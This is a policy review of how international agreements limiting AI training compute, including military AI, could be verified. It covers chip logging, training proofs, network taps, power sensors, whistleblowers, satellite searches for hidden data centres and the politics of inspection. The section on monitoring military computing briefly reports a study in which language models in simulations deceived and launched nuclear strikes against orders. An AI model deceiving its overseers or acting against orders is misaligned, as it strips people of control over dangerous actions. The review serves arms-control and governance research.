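For weapons, the most important limit is that the system does not cover small models. A single H100 at full speed could train a targeting model that takes 10²¹ FLOP, a size chosen only for illustration, in about 12 days. If the chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 31% of such runs would leave no snapshot, and inspectors would miss them even if they examined every chip in the world. Shavit names computer vision models for terrorist drones as a harm that his system would not prevent. The system is better suited to the large models that armed forces might use for planning or intelligence analysis.

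### Progress on checking transcripts

Shavit left open the problem of how to check transcripts. Researchers had already found ways to fool the existing method, which repeats selected segments of the training run. That method was also designed to catch cheats who would spend less on a forgery than on the original run, whereas a state might be willing to spend twice as much.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that takes little compute, so inspectors can apply it to every segment. A model does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. Inspectors can therefore check whether each saved copy of the weights shows this effect for the data listed in the transcript. In experiments on small language models, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. But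 Choi and colleagues do not claim that their methods are provably robust, and they assume that inspectors are allowed to see the confidential data and weights.

According to Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), the test is also better at detecting missing data than extra data. This is a serious weakness for arms control, because a state could train on everything it declared and then add a secret collection of military images. Their alternative records a compact summary of the weights at every step in a signed log, and repeats a random 1% of the steps during training. On models with up to 2 billion weights, it caught nearly all changes to the data large enough to alter a model's behaviour, and training took at most 19% longer. However, the practical version relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines, which they assume the developer cannot forge. That assumption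 may be reasonable for certifying scientific results, which is their purpose, but an intelligence service would have more skill and more reason to attempt a forgery.

Repeating a training step exactly is difficult because different chips round numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a short multiplication that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. These differences build up over a long run, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, and a cheat could hide small changes within the margin. Badash and colleagues removed much of this difficulty by working out the order of addition and the rounding in three generations of Nvidia chips. They can now reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without slowing the original run.

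Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, instead made training reproducible by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps, on several kinds of hardware, and get exactly the same result. This made training about five times slower than normal. The language model has 1.6 billion weights and, by the usual rule of thumb, took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, only four times as much as the illustrative targeting model. Donaghy and colleagues also published all the training data, which no military would do.

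A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that disclosure, because it lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Shavit considered such proofs far too slow for large training runs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that the proofs would multiply the cost about 500,000 times. In June 2026 they proposed a way to cut the developer's added cost to between 2% and 10%. The developer would publish hashes throughout the run, a device would record traffic between the servers, and the developer would have to prove only randomly selected steps.

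These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, or models that use only some of their weights for each input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural starting point for such proofs, because it changes only a small addition to the model and leaves the rest fixed.

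### Does training compute still track capability?

Monitoring large training runs is worthwhile only if the most dangerous models need such runs. In 2023, Shavit reported intense disagreement about this. He thought the most advanced models would probably keep needing more compute, but acknowledged that developers could often achieve a single narrow capability with much less.

Some regulators still use compute as a guide. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, although in 2025 the United States revoked an order that set a threshold of 10²⁶. Donaghy and colleagues' model is a small piece of evidence that compute matters. It was trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and scored lower on standard tests. The two models also differ in design and numerical precision, so compute may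 not explain the whole gap.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that models well below the compute thresholds can pose significant safety risks. Lowering the thresholds would disrupt much harmless academic and commercial work. The paper concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting any compute limit and eventually add tests of what models can do.

Reinforcement learning is harder to verify than the initial training run. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their training data before a run begins, so that they can't invent a transcript later, but in some forms of reinforcement learning the data do not exist until the model produces them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider reinforcement learning increasingly important to the abilities of leading models, though the initial training run remains the largest single use of training compute.

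This evidence is thin, but it supports Shavit's distinction. Building the most capable model of its day probably still takes enormous compute, while reaching any fixed level of danger may take less each year. If better methods cut the compute for a dangerous model from 9.9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the company with 100,000 chips would face about 7,600 inspections a year instead of 771. Faster chips would increase inspections further, because each training run would need fewer chips.

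### Monitoring military computing alone

Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring only the compute used for military AI. They consider compute limits on general-purpose models contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness, and they hope a narrower scheme would avoid most of these problems. Participating countries would share a system for measuring the compute their armed forces use to develop AI, and might later agree on limits.

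The proposal depends on the hypothesis that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, which Fujimoto and Benz say researchers still need to test. This is plausible for systems that advise commanders, since these may use the largest language models, but doubtful for drones. A model that recognises vehicles can be small, and its danger may depend more on how many drones carry it than on how long it was trained.

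Even for large models, the research that Fujimoto and Benz cite doesn't show that risk rises with compute. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models in simulated settings and found deception and catastrophic actions, including nuclear strikes launched against orders. Better reasoning did not reduce these behaviors, so more capable models may be no safer.

Inspectors would also have to tell military computing from civilian computing, which Fujimoto and Benz concede is difficult. For example, a state might accept a limit on training in its defence ministry's data centres, while a private company trains a large model on its own chips, which the agreement does not cover. The ministry could then copy the weights and adapt them to military use with a little further training. Its own compute would stay under the limit, and inspectors would find no violation.

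Partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies already provide a route for such transfers. Closing that route would require the agreement to cover commercial data centres as well, which would bring back the objections Fujimoto and Benz hoped to avoid.

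## Checking declared computing and finding hidden data centres

Under an agreement that covered commercial as well as military data centres, governments and companies would first declare which AI chips they own and what they have used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips were used as declared and that no undeclared computing exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, adapts these two checks from nuclear inspections, in which the IAEA checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete.

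Inspectors have to watch for four kinds of violation: false declarations, honest declarations of work that the agreement forbids, undeclared work in data centres they know about, and undeclared work in data centres they don't know about. A state planning to cheat will choose whichever kind inspectors monitor least well, so excellent checks on three of them will do little good if the fourth is neglected.

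The framework covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, so, like Shavit's, it misses small models. But Baker and colleagues include limits on large models specialised for military purposes among the rules inspectors could check.

They describe six "layers" of evidence. Three are technical (security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

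### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

The most direct evidence would come from inside the AI chips. Shavit's logging relies on secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved software. With Confidential Computing, two parties can run an agreed program on encrypted data that neither reveals to the other. Inspectors could use this to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

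Both features already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced forms of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute used some of these products to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The partners in that pilot all wanted it to work. Under a treaty, the same features would have to withstand an intelligence service, and their record is not encouraging. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security hardware. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed on-chip compute meters, proofs of training and hardware off-switches at the research stage, although these are the tools treaty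 verification needs most.

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Taps inside a cluster could record what the chips send one another, and inspectors could compare this with the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most secret hardware in the data centre to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to fit but reveal less. A single tap between servers would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. According to Baker and colleagues, how to establish from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

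*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a device that would tap only the data centre's connections to the outside world.

1. It intercepts each packet of data entering or leaving, rewrites the technical fields in which a sender could hide a message, and evens out the timing.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The owner can copy everything on that line to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
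3. The owner stores the contents.
4. Inspectors later pick hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks the result.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time, however heavy the traffic. The design also needs no processor that both sides trust, which avoids the problem of manufacturers' backdoors. However, it does not stop a secret computation and only makes the results hard to smuggle out. It therefore works better against smuggling a large model's weights, which fill many disks, than a war plan a few pages long. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, and they leave rerunning the work to others.

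The remaining technical layer is sensors that measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a single training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and well-run training reaches about half of that. The declared run should therefore have taken about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But an honest company would need all 7.2 million chip-hours for the declared run if its chips averaged 39% of full speed instead of 50%.

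Baker and colleagues would narrow this margin by comparing the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. Electricity meters are ordinary equipment, but the method also needs sensors that the owner can't tamper with and a secure cluster for rerunning samples of the work. Even with these in place, Baker and colleagues think the method best suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error.

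### Evidence from people

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, so they could start soonest. Large AI projects employ hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues outline, a state would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Each employee could check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and report anything false. All visits would be the same length, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

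Interviews might expose a violation that an employee is trying to conceal, for example if colleagues contradict each other. Inspectors would keep to agreed topics to protect trade secrets. They would have no reliable way to detect lies, and Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing one, because it could be abused.

National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into networks without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. But other governments cannot easily check such evidence, and the agency that holds it may refuse to reveal how it was obtained.

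All three methods have precedents, but nobody knows how often they would succeed against a determined state. A government could confine a violation to a small, carefully vetted group, which could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. But a government that also wants to fool the chips, taps and sensors will need additional specialists, any of whom might reveal the violation.

### Classified military data centres

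Under Baker and colleagues' framework, no actor may have a large undeclared cluster, so a defence ministry would presumably have to declare its data centres, as a company would. An enemy could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A data centre's contents are more sensitive than its location. Inspectors can rerun a sample of the work only if the owner has kept the data, which in a military system may include classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could keep the encrypted data on its own territory, perhaps for only a few days, or keep only a random sample. The tests would run on a "trusted cluster" like the one in Shavit's design. Inspectors would supply and operate the computers in a room guarded by the inspected state.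 The state would control everything that left the room, which might be only a yes or a no.

This is a serious answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and disclosure. But Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still have to be built, and an army would have to load its secret files onto machines supplied by its rival. Strong security can also hinder inspection. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop that found that network taps may conflict with the encrypted traffic required at the highest security level for AI models. The participants discussed workarounds and began planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

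Some of the stronger technical measures seem politically hopeless for military computing. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from inspectors, but a state at war would depend on its enemy's consent to use its own computers. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to agree before anyone cuts off a chip, which would reduce this risk but not remove it. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), owners must switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors check that it stays off. Checking that hardware is off is easy, but the rule would give an army a strong reason not to declare the hardware.

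Data centres may still be easier to inspect than weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers checks on data centres workable, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive domains such as weapons.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites would fail before the other checks.

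Koopmanschap and Barten began with who owns the world's AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly that many at most. Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

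Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although it may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is conspicuous on a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Electricity use is less distinctive, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock.

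Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW and poor below it, but they caution that the figure rests on a single analysis. In that analysis, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest site it missed drew only 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be well under 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

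These results apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. A state could put a data centre underground or inside a building that appears to have another use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether thermal, acoustic or visual surveillance could find a cluster on the seabed, a question it says nobody had seriously investigated. Few companies know how to build a seabed cluster, as Baker and colleagues point out, so intelligence agencies would at least know whose staff to approach.

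Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, roughly what Shavit projected for training a model with a trillion weights. Four draft agreements would cap the computing used for training, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each cap at 40% of full speed.

| H100s | Approximate power | Cooling | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
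|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP looks fairly safe from hidden sites, since a state would have to conceal a site close to the largest size for most of a year. A state could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month in a building that looks like a small hospital. The strictest cap would prevent the most but be by far the hardest to verify. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, so the same building will hold more computing power each year.

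In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because a state could spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Shavit's idea of registering new chips at the factory still looks workable, because only three companies make the fast memory the chips need and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If this tracking worked, a state could hide only chips it already had when the agreement began, though a million untraced chips would still be a large stock.

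### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that both numbers were political judgements, rather than seismological ones, about how much doubt a government would accept when every visit was also an opportunity to spy.

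Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring of AI could make agreement harder. He imagines that the United States and China promise to declare large training runs in advance. Records of chip use would help each side detect a secret run. With good enough analysis, the same records would also reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, the reliability of the country's computing and which sites do national-security work. A government would also have to consider what future software might extract from stored records, so it would hand over less. That would leave more doubt about whether it was complying, and opponents of the agreement on the other side would use the doubt to demand more access, which would revive the original fear of spying.

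The 1963 dispute supports only part of this argument. Doubt did lead to a demand for access, but the doubt came from poor instruments rather than good ones. The later history of the test ban suggests that better monitoring can help, since an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty then adopted. Daley's argument about improved monitoring is therefore mainly a prediction about AI. It is plausible because records of chip use reveal far more about a country than records of earthquakes do.

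Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. He argues that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but considers it conjecture that this could succeed against a state.

The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose comes close to this ideal. If it outputs only a yes or a no, even much better software can extract little from the answer, and a government has less reason to hold back its records. But when the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for clarification, then investigate more intensively, then let the tests reveal more, and as a last resort read the developer's code, which they admit would break confidentiality. This closely resembles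 the escalation that Daley fears. Ambiguous results could also be common, because measurements of power use may not distinguish a secret training run from an honest company's inefficient software.

Filtering helps even less with undeclared sites. An inspector who suspects that a military warehouse contains a data centre has to look inside, whatever else the army keeps there. Suppose satellite images narrow the search to 300 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which hides a cluster. Seven random visits a year would have a 2.3% chance of finding it, and three would have a 1% chance. A good tip would improve those odds far more than four extra visits, but a treaty can't guarantee one, so negotiators would probably argue about the number of visits again.

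Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty but not the methods. Opponents could still object, but they would find it harder to claim that every imaginable evasion proves the agreement unverifiable. He also wants chip makers, laboratories and government agencies to run joint trials before negotiating positions become fixed, in much shorter cycles than the two decades the seismologists took. He expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

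Some groundwork for joint trials has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. It concludes that existing methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both governments will take further research and testing with public authorities and industry.
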